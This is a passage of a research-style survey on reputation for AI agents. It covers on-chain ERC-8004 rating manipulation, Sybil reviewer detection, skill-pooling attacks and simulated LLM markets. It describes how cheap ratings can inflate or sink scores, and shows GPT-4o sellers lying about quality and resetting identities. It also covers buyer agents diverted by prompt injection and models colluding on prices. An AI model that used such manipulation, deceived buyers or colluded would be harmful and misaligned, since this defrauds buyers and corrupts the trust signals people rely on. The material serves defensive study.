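| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents had little more than a name. On Ethereum, 53% had no registration file. Across the three chains, 49,187 agents shared the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", and nearly all were on BNB Smart Chain.

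The values were hard to compare because the standard lets reviewers record almost anything. In SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, for example, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560 are both stored as 560, although a high number is bad for response time and good for revenue. Filtering by tag does not fully solve this. Half of the Ethereum ratings tagged "review" lay between 4 and 86, with a median of 4, so some reviewers had probably marked out of five and others out of a hundred.

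Few ratings came with any sign that the reviewer had hired the agent. Xiong and colleagues looked in the linked files for a payment or a task number, and found neither for at least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain. They then checked whether Base reviewers had paid anyone through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services in the digital dollar USDC. Only 6.2% had ever sent a payment of the type x402 uses. The researchers call this test generous because it counted a payment to any agent, but it would also have missed real customers who paid in a different currency or from a different wallet.

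### How far one rating can move an average

Suppose A finds an invoice agent with ten ratings that average 80. The single new rating that would move the average to any chosen target is:

new rating = (n + 1) × target − n × current average

Suppose an agent has 10 ratings averaging 80. Its owner could raise the average to 90 with one rating of 190 (11 × 90 − 10 × 80), and a competitor could reduce it to zero with one rating of −800. The contract would accept both, because it allows any positive or negative whole number with up to 38 digits. Even a long record offers little protection. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

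A scorer can prevent this by ignoring values outside 0 to 100, as Quicknode does. The owner then needs several perfect ratings:

k = n × (target − current average) / (100 − target), rounded up

For the invoice agent, k = 10 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90) = 10. The agent would then have twenty ratings that average 90, at a cost of about 3 cents on Base or 55 cents on Ethereum.

A good score takes fewer ratings to lower than to raise. If an agent has ten ratings averaging 95, one zero reduces the average to 86, and raising it to 90 then takes four perfect ratings.

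Real agents were easier targets than these examples suggest, because most had only a few ratings. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each chain needed one perfect rating to reach 90, and 68–88% needed five or fewer. The fee for one rating was between $0.0027 and $0.055.

The researchers also looked at what agents earn. Among Base agents with traceable payments, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating there. This is only a rough guide to what manipulation could be worth, because it measures past income, not what a cheat could take from the next customer, and the researchers could trace only some of the payments. The sum is also small. The greater danger is that the cost of a rating would not rise if the same agents began to handle thousands of dollars.

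### Reviewers with a shared first funder

A new wallet usually needs some cryptocurrency before it can pay a fee, and the blockchain records which address sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it, then to that address's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same address as a possible coordinated group. They combined the results from all three chains, so they could link a reviewer on Base to one on Ethereum if the same address had funded both.

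This method can flag innocent people. If 300 strangers buy their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange, and the exchange sends it from one wallet, they all have the same first funder and would look like one group. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but do not mention excluding exchanges, whose wallets are often ordinary addresses. A platform that gives newcomers money for their first fees would create the same false link, as would someone who sends a few friends their first cryptocurrency.

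The method can also miss real groups, because an attacker can fund each wallet from a different exchange account or through a smart contract. When Xiong and colleagues examined contract-funded wallets separately, they found that one operator on Base had used a contract to fund 80 reviewer wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then did nothing more.

Some flagged groups behaved in ways that make an innocent explanation less likely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. They submitted 6,295 of these within 24 hours, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. They almost certainly used software, but that does not prove deceit, because a monitoring service that openly tests thousands of agents would also produce repetitive ratings from a few addresses. Liu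 (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that one address had written 645 of the 980 ratings of the first 10,000 agents, and cautions that such concentration does not establish malice.

Few ratings include a proof of payment. On Base, the method flagged 713 of 770 such ratings (92.6%), the same rate as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are worthless because nobody checks them. But 669 of the 770 cited a payment code that matched a real transaction, including at least 612 of the flagged ratings. Either owners were buying from their own agents, or the method flagged real customers whose wallets had a common origin. The data cannot show which, because the payments went through a shared escrow account that hides who was paid.

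The 59% to 91% figures are therefore better read as the share of reviewers whose wallets have a common origin than as the share who cheated. Even so, a buyer who wants independent opinions has good reason to discount ratings from those wallets. Without those ratings, 82% of the rated agents on the three chains would have none.

Among agents that kept some ratings, removing those from flagged reviewers had different effects on each chain. On Ethereum, the median score fell by 11 points overall and by 15.9 points for agents that listed a service, which are the ones a buyer might hire. This fits a campaign to inflate scores. On BNB Smart Chain, the median rose by 9.1 points, so flagged reviewers had been harsher than the others. On Base, the median barely changed, and flagged reviewers had rated almost every kind of agent, including 98.5% of the rated agents that had no registration file. High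 ratings would not bring customers to an agent with an empty listing, so much of this activity may have had some other purpose. The study did not examine whether false ratings had cost any buyer money.

### Agents rarely rate other agents

A transitive score needs chains of trust, which can form only if those who give ratings also receive them. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) looked for such chains in Ethereum's records up to 9 June 2026. Most ratings came from ordinary wallets, and agents seldom rated one another. The network was sparse, with few clusters. About 95% of the agents had no clients on record, and only 35 had more than four.

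Some of the ordinary wallets may belong to agents. The later draft of the standard advised agents to submit ratings from their registered wallets, but an agent that uses another wallet looks the same as a human reviewer.

People who replied to the analysis on a research forum objected more broadly that most dealings between agents take place off the blockchain. One argued that the ratings therefore capture only "a projection of trust activity, not trust itself". A sparse record does not prove that agents have no trusted partners. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limitation and blamed Ethereum's high fees, noting that Base had far more feedback. But Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the ratings on Base, so its larger network may be no more accurate.

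The evidence from ERC-8004 so far is therefore more about raw ratings than about transitive trust. Nobody has yet run EigenTrust or maximum flow on a registry full of real agents that rate one another. A personalised score would ignore most of the suspicious reviewers, but there are so few links that most honest agents would have no chain leading to them either.

An agent's ratings on one chain are also a poor predictor of its ratings on another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all of them averaged 90 to 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their Base averages ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of averages had no meaningful correlation.

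### Proposed repairs and later changes

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the standard's designers and recommend six repairs:

- Define one test of whether a listed agent is live, and hide those that fail it.
- Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and create one standard tag for overall quality.
- Use a median or an average that drops extreme values, and limit how much each reviewer counts.
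- Tie each rating to a payment or task that the contract can verify.
- Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example by requiring a deposit that reviewers forfeit if they lose a dispute.
- Treat wallets with a common funder or the same verified identity as one reviewer, and extend the ban on rating one's own agent to all of the owner's linked wallets.

The researchers did not test these repairs, and several would fail if used alone. Limiting each reviewer's weight would deal with the reviewer on Base who rated the same agent 1,181 times, but the owner could spread those ratings over 1,181 wallets. A median stops a single extreme rating from deciding the score, but an attacker could control the median of ten honest ratings by adding about ten false ones, which cost 3 cents on Base. If reviews required a payment, an owner could use one agent to buy from another, like the refunded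 purchases on Taobao. Grouping wallets by funder would make evasion harder, but all honest customers of one exchange might then share a single vote.

Deposits are more promising because a false rating could cost its writer money. But somebody has to decide disputes, and the evidence about an agent's work is usually off the blockchain. In the standard's discussion thread, also titled *ERC-8004*, a developer presented AgentBond, a system in which agents lock up money and lose it if they fail a client. Reviewers settle disputes by a two-to-one vote. AgentBond also calculates a reputation from completed jobs and past penalties. The developer wrote that "you can't fake this" because every data point is a transaction, but fake customers could still make real transactions. At the time of the post, AgentBond was running only on a test network.

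*Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026) describes ERC-8294, a draft that the Pocket Network Foundation and its partners submitted in June 2026 to extend ERC-8004 without changing its contracts. The draft would let a group of validators, instead of a single address, check an agent's work. A buyer could specify how many validators must take part and how many separate operators must run them. This addresses the lack of evidence behind ratings, but someone still has to establish that the operators are separate, which is the problem Douceur identified.

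*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would link an agent's identities on different chains and combine their records. A penalty on one chain would stay with the combined identity even after the owner removed the link, though the owner could still whitewash the record by creating a new combined identity. Xiong and colleagues advise fixing the ratings on each chain before combining them, so that false praise from the weakest chain doesn't spread to the rest. *AgentValve* cites their results as a reason to limit what a buyer can lose when a score is wrong.

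The registry has kept growing despite these proposals. ASPERN, a site that tracks agents and their payments on public blockchains, counted 941,317 registrations and 735,701 ratings in October 2026, and 2,358,039 registrations and 911,582 ratings at the start of December. The site changed its description of the registration count in between, so some of the increase in registrations may come from wider coverage. The share of ratings written by the ten busiest addresses fell from 42% to 34%, but that still averages about 31,000 ratings per address.

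As more agents registered, the share of rated agents with exactly one reviewer rose from 81% in October to 92% in December, when 236,802 agents had ratings. For agents with one reviewer, capping each reviewer's influence and taking a median would make no difference, because the score would still be one reviewer's opinion.

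## Trust carried from one skill to another

ERC-8004 lets reviewers tag what a rating measures, but most of its rated agents have only one reviewer, so dividing their ratings by skill would leave buyers with even less evidence for each skill. But a single overall score can lead a buyer to the wrong agent. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate in automated tests. A newer agent has done 50 debugging tasks with 88% success and 30 security audits with 85% success, and human experts checked the audits. A client needs an audit of a smart contract that handles $10 million. The first agent has the better overall average, 92% against 87%, but nothing in its record shows that it can audit.

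Chishti and colleagues propose keeping a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. For the audit, the client would look only at the agents' security cards, and an expert's review would count for more than an automated scan. Human labour markets offer some support for this. In *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016) studied more than a million tasks on oDesk, a freelance hiring site. Models that estimated a worker's quality separately for each category were up to 25% more accurate than simpler predictions based on past feedback.

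Scoring each skill separately leaves little evidence behind each score. An agent with 60 completed jobs in 20 skills has an average of three results per skill, and with only three results, one lucky job can change a score by a third. Designers therefore also use evidence from related skills.

### The pooling formula

Xia and Wang, in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, describe this borrowing with one formula. To estimate how well an agent will do in a target skill, it takes a weighted average of the agent's results in all skills:

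estimate = sum of (weight × number of results × average result) / sum of (weight × number of results)

Results run from 0 (failure) to 1 (success). The target skill has a weight of 1, and every other skill has a weight between 0 and 1. If the other weights are all 0, each skill has its own score. If they are all 1, the agent has one score for all skills.

Suppose an agent has split restaurant bills twice, succeeding once, and has made 20 payments with an average result of 0.9. With a weight of 0.1, the 20 payments count as two results, and the estimate for splitting bills is:

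(2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.9) / (2 + 0.1 × 20) = 2.8 / 4 = 0.70

Carrying trust from one skill to another makes sense if agents that are good at one tend to be good at the other, which is common among AI models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single general factor behind the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one number per model is enough to predict most of its results on 39 benchmarks.

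However, these correlations may be a poor guide for a buyer. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.68 between those in the same category, so knowing that two tasks look alike is little help in deciding how much trust to carry from one to the other. It cautions that the figures depend on which models were tested, because newer models with more training tend to be better at everything. A buyer usually chooses among current agents of similar strength, whose skills may be less closely linked.

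### When separate scores help

Xia and Wang first tested the formula on 12 simulated agents with four skills, arranged in two related pairs. Borrowing between related skills helped most when the agents differed widely, each had few results, and the related skills were strongly correlated. They measured regret, the gap in true ability between the best available agent and the one chosen. When the agents differed widely and had one result per skill, borrowing reduced average regret from 0.176 to 0.107.

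The benefit disappears if any of these conditions fails. When agents are much alike, one overall score works just as well. When each skill has plenty of results, there is no need to borrow. When skills are unrelated, borrowing as if they were related makes the choices worse. To prevent this, Xia and Wang set each weight according to the measured correlation between the two skills, with no borrowing if it is zero or negative. A maximum weight of 0.1 gave nearly all the benefit, so they used that in their later tests.

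They then looked for these conditions in published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. The 14 agents combined four language models from 2024, which are far weaker than today's, with several ways of organising an agent's work. Each agent attempted the same 168 tasks, and the researchers assigned each task to one of seven apps.

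The agent with the best overall score completed 48.8% of the tasks. Using the best agent for each app would have raised this to 54.2%. Using the best agent for each task would have raised it to 79.8%, but nobody could know in advance which agent that would be. The best agent varied by app. An agent built on GPT-4 Turbo was best with the phone app, while two agents built on GPT-4o were best with Venmo payments and Spotify respectively.

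Some of the gain is probably luck, because Xia and Wang chose each app's best agent using the same results they used to measure the gain. With about 24 tasks per app, a success rate can easily be off by ten percentage points, and the luckiest of the 14 agents would tend to come first. On a 0-to-1 score that gives credit for partial success, the gain was 0.04. It was 0.06 to 0.09 when they split the tasks by difficulty, which left 9 to 12 per app, and 0.01 in a harder set with about 48 per app. They attribute this pattern to differences in how strongly the skills were correlated, but luck would also produce it.

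### One result that outranks twenty

Suppose agent M has never made a payment but has one perfect result in taking notes, which the formula treats as a related skill with a weight of 0.1. M's estimate for payments is:

(0.1 × 1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 1

The weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. It would also cancel if it were 0.001, or if M had a thousand perfect results instead of one. An honest agent with 20 payments averaging 0.9 gets an estimate of 0.9 and ranks below M. Even if that agent also had 20 perfect results in taking notes, its estimate would rise only to 0.91. A low weight reduces the influence of related evidence only relative to direct evidence, and M has no direct evidence.

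EigenTrust's shares have a similar weakness, which is how Larry gained so much from one tiny upload to Ted.

To measure the damage, Xia and Wang added to the AppWorld results an invented agent with perfect results in the note-taking app, no results in the phone app, and no ability to do phone tasks. The two skills had a correlation of 0.86 among the real agents, so borrowing between them looked well justified. The formula ranked the invented agent first for phone tasks. Regret rose from 0 to 0.94, nearly the worst possible outcome, because the best real agent scored 0.94 on these tasks and the invented one would score nothing. The attack worked at every weight they report from 0.05 upwards, and the algebra implies that any weight above zero would work.

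The invented agent also distorted the check of whether separate scores were worthwhile. Without the invented agent, choosing the best phone agent appeared to improve results by 0.19. Including it turned that apparent gain into a loss of 0.06, because its perfect record gave it an overall average of 1, higher than any real agent's. An operator who trusted the 0.06 loss would go back to a single overall score. The 0.19 gain may also be too high. It matches the difference between the best phone agent's 0.94 on phone tasks and the best overall agent's average of 0.74 across all seven apps, so part of it may only mean that phone tasks were easier.

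*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) describes an older, related attack called value imbalance, in which a seller builds a reputation by completing small sales honestly, then uses it to cheat on large ones. The eBay seller who went from one-cent sales to plots of land could have done this. In the paper's simulated markets, sellers could cheat successfully without knowing which trust system the buyers used.

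Every result in M's record can be true. M did take the notes, and signatures or cryptographic proofs would confirm it. Xia and Wang contrast this with agents exaggerating their abilities, which verified records can expose. Jia Tan's harmless patches were also genuine, but Tan needed more than two years to build a record, whereas M needs one job.

### Which defences work

Xia and Wang found that most of the obvious defences fail:

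- Limiting how many related results count does not help, because one is enough.
- Capping the contribution from related skills left the attack's full effect in place.
- Setting the weights by measured correlation, which protected honest agents in the simulations, fails because note-taking and phone skills really are correlated among honest agents. That correlation says nothing about an agent built to exploit it.
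- Flagging agents with perfect related results and no direct ones caught every attacker without false alarms, but a flag changes nothing unless the system acts on it.

Splitting the related results among up to six fake identities did not weaken the attack either, because each identity still had a perfect average. A new identity with eight note-taking results did equally well, so an agent with a bad record could escape it by switching identities.

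One rule did stop the attack and brought regret back to 0. It allows borrowing only for agents that have direct results in the target skill. An attacker can get around the rule by attempting one phone task and failing, because a failure is also a direct result. But that failure counts against the attacker at full weight, so it needed 64 perfect note-taking results to regain first place. With two or more failures, 64 were not enough.

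These figures assume that the attacker fails every phone task. If it completes one easy task, its direct record is one success out of one, and the estimate is 1 again, with or without borrowing. This happens because the formula computes an average and ignores how much evidence supports it.

Laplace's rule, which gave Jia Tan's 500 patches a score of 0.998, corrects for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. M's single note-taking result, weighted at a tenth, would then score 1.1 / 2.1, or 0.52, and the honest agent's 18 successes in 20 payments would score 19 / 22, or 0.86. Because the weight no longer cancels, M would need 54 perfect note-taking results to overtake the honest agent, or 107 if the weight were halved. Low weights and limits on related results would therefore work again. Jøsang's notation has a similar effect, because an opinion based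 on little evidence stays close to what people expect of strangers. Xia and Wang did not test such a correction. The correction would make the attack harder but not rule it out, since customers would be paying M for those 54 jobs.

### The cost to honest newcomers

The rule against borrowing trust without direct results treats an honest agent trying a new skill like an attacker. The AppWorld test could not measure how much this matters, because all 14 agents had attempted tasks in every app. According to *Atelier* (2016), human online workers also struggle to get hired for a newly learned skill because their reputation in the old one does not transfer, and this discourages some from learning new skills at all. Atelier's solution was a short internship that gave workers real experience and a first rating in the new field.

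Chishti and colleagues go further than Xia and Wang, since their separate cards never use evidence from one another. They argue that performance in one domain doesn't predict performance in another, a stronger claim than the benchmark correlations support. But their example shows why a client might want the stricter rule. If the debugging specialist had done no audits, the pooling formula with a weight of 0.1 would give it 0.92 for security work. The agent with 30 audits would get (30 × 0.85 + 5 × 0.88) / 35, or 0.85, and lose the job. Even with nobody attacking the system, the formula would put an untested agent ahead of a tested one for a job with $10 million at stake.

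Chishti and colleagues would let the debugging specialist build up a security card by starting with low-stakes audits under expert review, instead of borrowing trust from another skill. They suggest that newcomers could also do demonstration tasks or put down a larger deposit, but they leave the right balance to later research. *AgentReputation* presents a design without an experiment. It ranks methods of checking by strength but doesn't settle how to measure that strength.

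### TrustFlow: passing trust only where topics match

Xia and Wang set aside trust passed between raters. In their study a program checks each result, so it doesn't matter who forwards the record, and the shortage is of results for each skill rather than opinions about strangers. They note that this does not work for services such as translation or summarising, where no program can settle whether the work was good. Buyers then have to rely on one another's judgement, so trust must again pass along chains of raters.

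*TrustFlow*, by Volodymyr Seliuchenko, is a method for keeping such chains on topic. It gives each agent a list of 384 numbers instead of one score. A language model converts text into lists of the same kind, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. An agent's list can be pictured as an arrow whose direction shows what the agent is known for and whose length shows how much it is trusted. When one agent hires another, the content of the job also becomes an arrow, and only the part of the hiring agent's reputation that points the same way passes to the hired agent.

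Suppose there are only two topics, and agent H has a reputation of 0.9 in medicine and 0.1 in finance. H hires only agent M, and each step passes on 85% of the trust, as in PageRank. M gains 0.85 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77 in medicine if the job is medical, but only 0.85 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09 in finance if the job is financial. EigenTrust would pass on the same amount in both cases. Agents also start with some reputation, based on their published material and outside signals such as their reputation on other platforms.

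This is a gradual version of Jøsang's rule that the final task must fall within the scope of every earlier link, but it leaves out his other distinction, between doing a job and recommending someone for it. H earned its standing in medicine as a provider, but TrustFlow treats that standing as authority to judge other medical agents. EigenTrust's spies, which did good work and vouched for cheats, could exploit this by staying within one topic.

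Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 invented agents in eight fields, using ten search queries. Without an attack, 78% of the agents in the top five results belonged to the right field.

| Attack | What the attackers did | Right field in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes in another field | Two finance agents hired each other repeatedly and made many calls to five well-connected agents | 78% |
| Fakes in the same field | Two medical agents did the same with four other medical agents | 74% |
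| Laundering | An attacker made many calls to a clean agent, which called a well-connected one | 78% |
| Vote ring | Five finance agents hired one another in a closed loop | 80% |

The small changes are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Ten queries with five places each make 50 places, so the worst attack changed the total by only two. More seriously, the measure is based on an agent's field, not its honesty or the quality of its work, so a dishonest finance agent that came first in a search for finance agents would count as a correct result. This may be why the vote ring appeared to improve the ranking. Seliuchenko also reports that the two malicious agents ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50, which is better evidence but covers only one pair.

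Two of the attacks also sent trust in a direction that could not help the attacker. In TrustFlow, an agent that calls another passes trust to it, so the finance agents gave trust away when they called well-connected agents. The laundering test had the same flaw, and Seliuchenko attributes its result to reputation flowing downstream, away from the malicious source. None of the four tests included what a real attacker would try, which is to get a well-connected agent to call it, for instance by doing a few jobs well.

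Topic matching also depends on knowing what a job was about. In the test, 612 of the 682 interactions had hidden content, as private calls between agents often would. TrustFlow estimated the topic of those interactions by averaging the two agents' descriptions of themselves, and gave the interactions less weight. An agent could therefore call itself a medical specialist and have its hidden jobs count partly as medicine. Among the attacks that TrustFlow does not handle, Seliuchenko lists interactions designed to distort this estimate.

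Fakes in the same field were the hardest to stop because their dealings looked like ordinary business. Other users' reports of misconduct reversed the pair's gains, but this defense requires somebody to notice and report the fakes. The tests did not include attackers who file false reports against honest competitors.

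## Markets of language-model agents: how AI sellers, buyers and raters behave

Older reputation systems were built around human habits and costs. Customers on eBay seldom complained, and Taobao sellers had to pay a worker for each fake purchase. AI agents may cheat, rate and detect cheating differently, and several research teams have put language models into simulated markets to find out whether they do.

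### Sellers that could lie about quality

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built a market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each run lasted ten rounds, and the researchers did five runs under each set of rules. The sellers' instructions told them to maximise their total profit and said they could advertise any quality, whatever they had actually made. The market fixed the prices, which made lying the most profitable choice:

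| What the seller did | Seller's profit per item | Buyer's gain per item |
|---|---|---|
| Sold high quality as high quality | $4 | $4 |
| Sold low quality as low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Sold low quality as high quality | $6 | −$4 |

Before paying, buyers saw the advertised quality and how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings the seller had. After paying, they learned the true quality and could rate the purchase. New ratings took time to appear, and from a certain round onwards a seller could wipe its record and start again. The score was global and based on other buyers' direct dealings with the seller, not on chains of trust. Only real customers could rate, so fake reviewers could not take part.

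When ratings were the only restraint on sellers, they sold an average of 357 items per run, and 46 of these (13%) were low-quality goods sold as high quality. The paper also reports 132 falsely advertised items per run, or 26% of listings, for the same kind of market. These figures are hard to reconcile because every listed item sold. Sellers also wiped their records about 11 times per run, or roughly once per seller.

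The buyers bought everything on offer, whatever the seller's ratings. This was reasonable, since more than four-fifths of the items advertised as high quality were genuine, and a buyer who took them all gained about $2.60 on each. But as a result, bad ratings did not reduce a seller's sales. Lei and colleagues calculate that a seller interested only in profit would have lied about every item in every round and made $54 a round, compared with $16 for an honest seller of high-quality goods. The GPT-4o sellers averaged about $12. They cheated without being told to, but far less than would have been most profitable, and they earned less than they would have by being honest. Their instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers, so they may have limited their cheating to avoid losing sales.

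In every round the researchers also asked the sellers what they would do in five hypothetical situations, with two options for each. All the sellers chose to sell low quality if the market was about to close for good. They chose to reset a damaged identity 63% of the time, and to exploit buyers' ignorance at the start of the market 43% of the time. These answers are weaker evidence than the sales. In the question about resetting, every seller was described as having many bad reviews for past fraud, whether or not it did. In another question, cutting prices to build a reputation quickly was classed as exploitation, although many honest shops do this and sellers in this market could not. Human sellers also cheat before leaving a market. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

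A second version of the market let sellers stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer who received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake, leaving the seller with a $2 loss instead of a $6 profit. Sales made on false claims fell from 46 to 14 per run, and the buyers' total gain nearly doubled, from $776 to $1,485. Stakes were optional, and buyers still accepted some false claims that had no stake behind them, so a seller that cared only about profit would have kept lying without staking.

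The researchers then posted messages to the sellers about rising fees, a price war or urgent debts. With ratings alone, there were 7 to 10 false sales per run, far fewer than in the market without these messages. But sellers could also message one another in these runs, unlike in the earlier ones, so it is unclear what caused the drop. Stakes made little difference during the price war, with 8 false sales per run instead of 10.

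A simulation like this is good for comparing rules, because the model and the prices stay the same while the rules change. It can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents cheat, because real agents have owners whom a customer can sue, often have instructions to behave honestly, and seldom know which sale will be their last. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents rate honestly, because the buyers were instructed to do so and had nothing to gain by lying.

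### Buyers that believed fake credentials

Microsoft researchers tested the buying side more directly in Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where AI assistants ordered meals or hired building contractors from AI agents representing invented businesses. Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as a mention in the Michelin Guide, "50,000+ satisfied customers" or a warning about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, text written to look like an instruction the assistant must obey.

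Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although aggressive prompt injection diverted some of Gemini's orders. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to fool. Prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. The two small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or invented reviews.

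This suggests that stronger models make more sceptical buyers, but none of the businesses in the test had genuine credentials. The test therefore could not show whether an assistant was telling true claims from false ones or ignoring every award and review. An assistant that ignores all praise would also get no benefit from a trust score.

All the models shared a different weakness. They accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, more than anything else it could do. An agent that buys this way would make little use of a trust score, however accurate, unless its owner required it to compare scores before paying. The market was also static, so neither side could learn from earlier dealings.

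### Sellers that fixed prices

Most experiments on collusion have been about prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models traded in a market where buyers and sellers both name prices. Sellers coordinated their prices more when they could message one another, and GPT-4.1 coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oversight by a regulator reduced the coordination, but urgency could sustain it anyway. Sellers often earned less in the sessions where they colluded more.

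Agents may not need to exchange messages to collude. Lei and colleagues cite work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which language models set prices above the competitive level with no way to communicate. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), rival bidders lowered their bids together over ten rounds and saved money. This result is weaker evidence that agents tend to collude, because the bidders' instructions described the plan, including how to signal cooperation and punish a rival that stopped cooperating.

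Trading praise should be easier than fixing prices, because two sellers that keep prices high must each resist undercutting the other, while two agents lose nothing by giving each other five stars. These experiments do not test that directly, but they are a reason not to assume that separately owned agents will rate one another independently.

### Gossip that sustained cooperation

Shared opinions can also make agents behave better. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which agents meet in random pairs and no pair meets twice. One agent, the donor, can give up a little so that the other, the recipient, gains more. The recipient can never return the favor, so a selfish donor has no reason to give unless others hear about it. In the next round, the donor becomes a recipient and depends on another agent's generosity.

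In the version with gossip, each recipient published a comment about the donor for everyone to read. Refusing to give saves the cost c now but may lose the benefit b in the next round. If agents value the next round's income at a fraction γ of today's, giving can be worthwhile when:

γ × b ≥ c

Eight models played the game. Without gossip, six of them never gave anything, and the other two gave 8% and 36% of the time. With gossip, all eight gave between 60% and 100% of the time. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2007 laboratory study in which human participants also acted on reports from third parties, even when the reports were unreliable.

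The agents also coped with some dishonest gossip. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that praised each other, smeared everyone else and never gave anything. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still ended up better off than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept refusing to give. This is encouraging, but a Sybil attack could add thousands of attackers rather than two, and most buyers in a large market would have no experience of their own to compare with the gossip.

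Replacing the written comments with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had been told which number meant "good". Even when told, several models cooperated less than they had with written comments. Many agent registries store ratings as numbers. This result suggests that the accompanying text is worth keeping, although an attacker can hide a prompt injection in it.

When a donor refused, models built for step-by-step reasoning usually condemned it, while ordinary chat models mostly made neutral remarks. Scores on eBay were inflated because users were reluctant to complain. The reasoning models did not show this reluctance, but they also risked less by complaining, since they would never meet the same donor again.

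The reasoning models also followed their incentives closely when they knew how many rounds the game would last. They mostly refused to give, even with gossip, while some chat models kept giving. The sellers in Lei and colleagues' market knew there would be ten rounds, so a stronger model in their place might cheat more than GPT-4o did, unless its training had made it honest even when lying was profitable.

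### Why nine raters may count as two

AI raters already help decide who gets paid. In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, which holds a buyer's payment until an "evaluator agent" has judged whether the work meets the agreed terms. They warn that an attacker could target the evaluator. Using several evaluators seems safer, but less so if they make the same mistakes.

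A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent raters a group is worth. If k raters' errors have an average correlation of r, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 that they always err together, then:

effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more raters hardly helps:

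| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

Copies of one model with similar instructions would probably belong towards the right of the table. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The best single judge clearly beat the majority vote on two of the three sets of sentences and matched it on the third. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

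People also share errors, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters on the same tasks, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the "right" answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so a reading that only the models shared counted as an error. However, on a separate test with fixed answers, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.0 independent raters.

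Choosing raters from different companies does less to prevent shared errors than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve. Models used as graders overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. A provider could therefore get higher ratings from buyers whose agents run on a model related to its own.

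Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of shared errors from that of plain inaccuracy. If two raters each accept bad work with probability p, the chance that both accept the same piece is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

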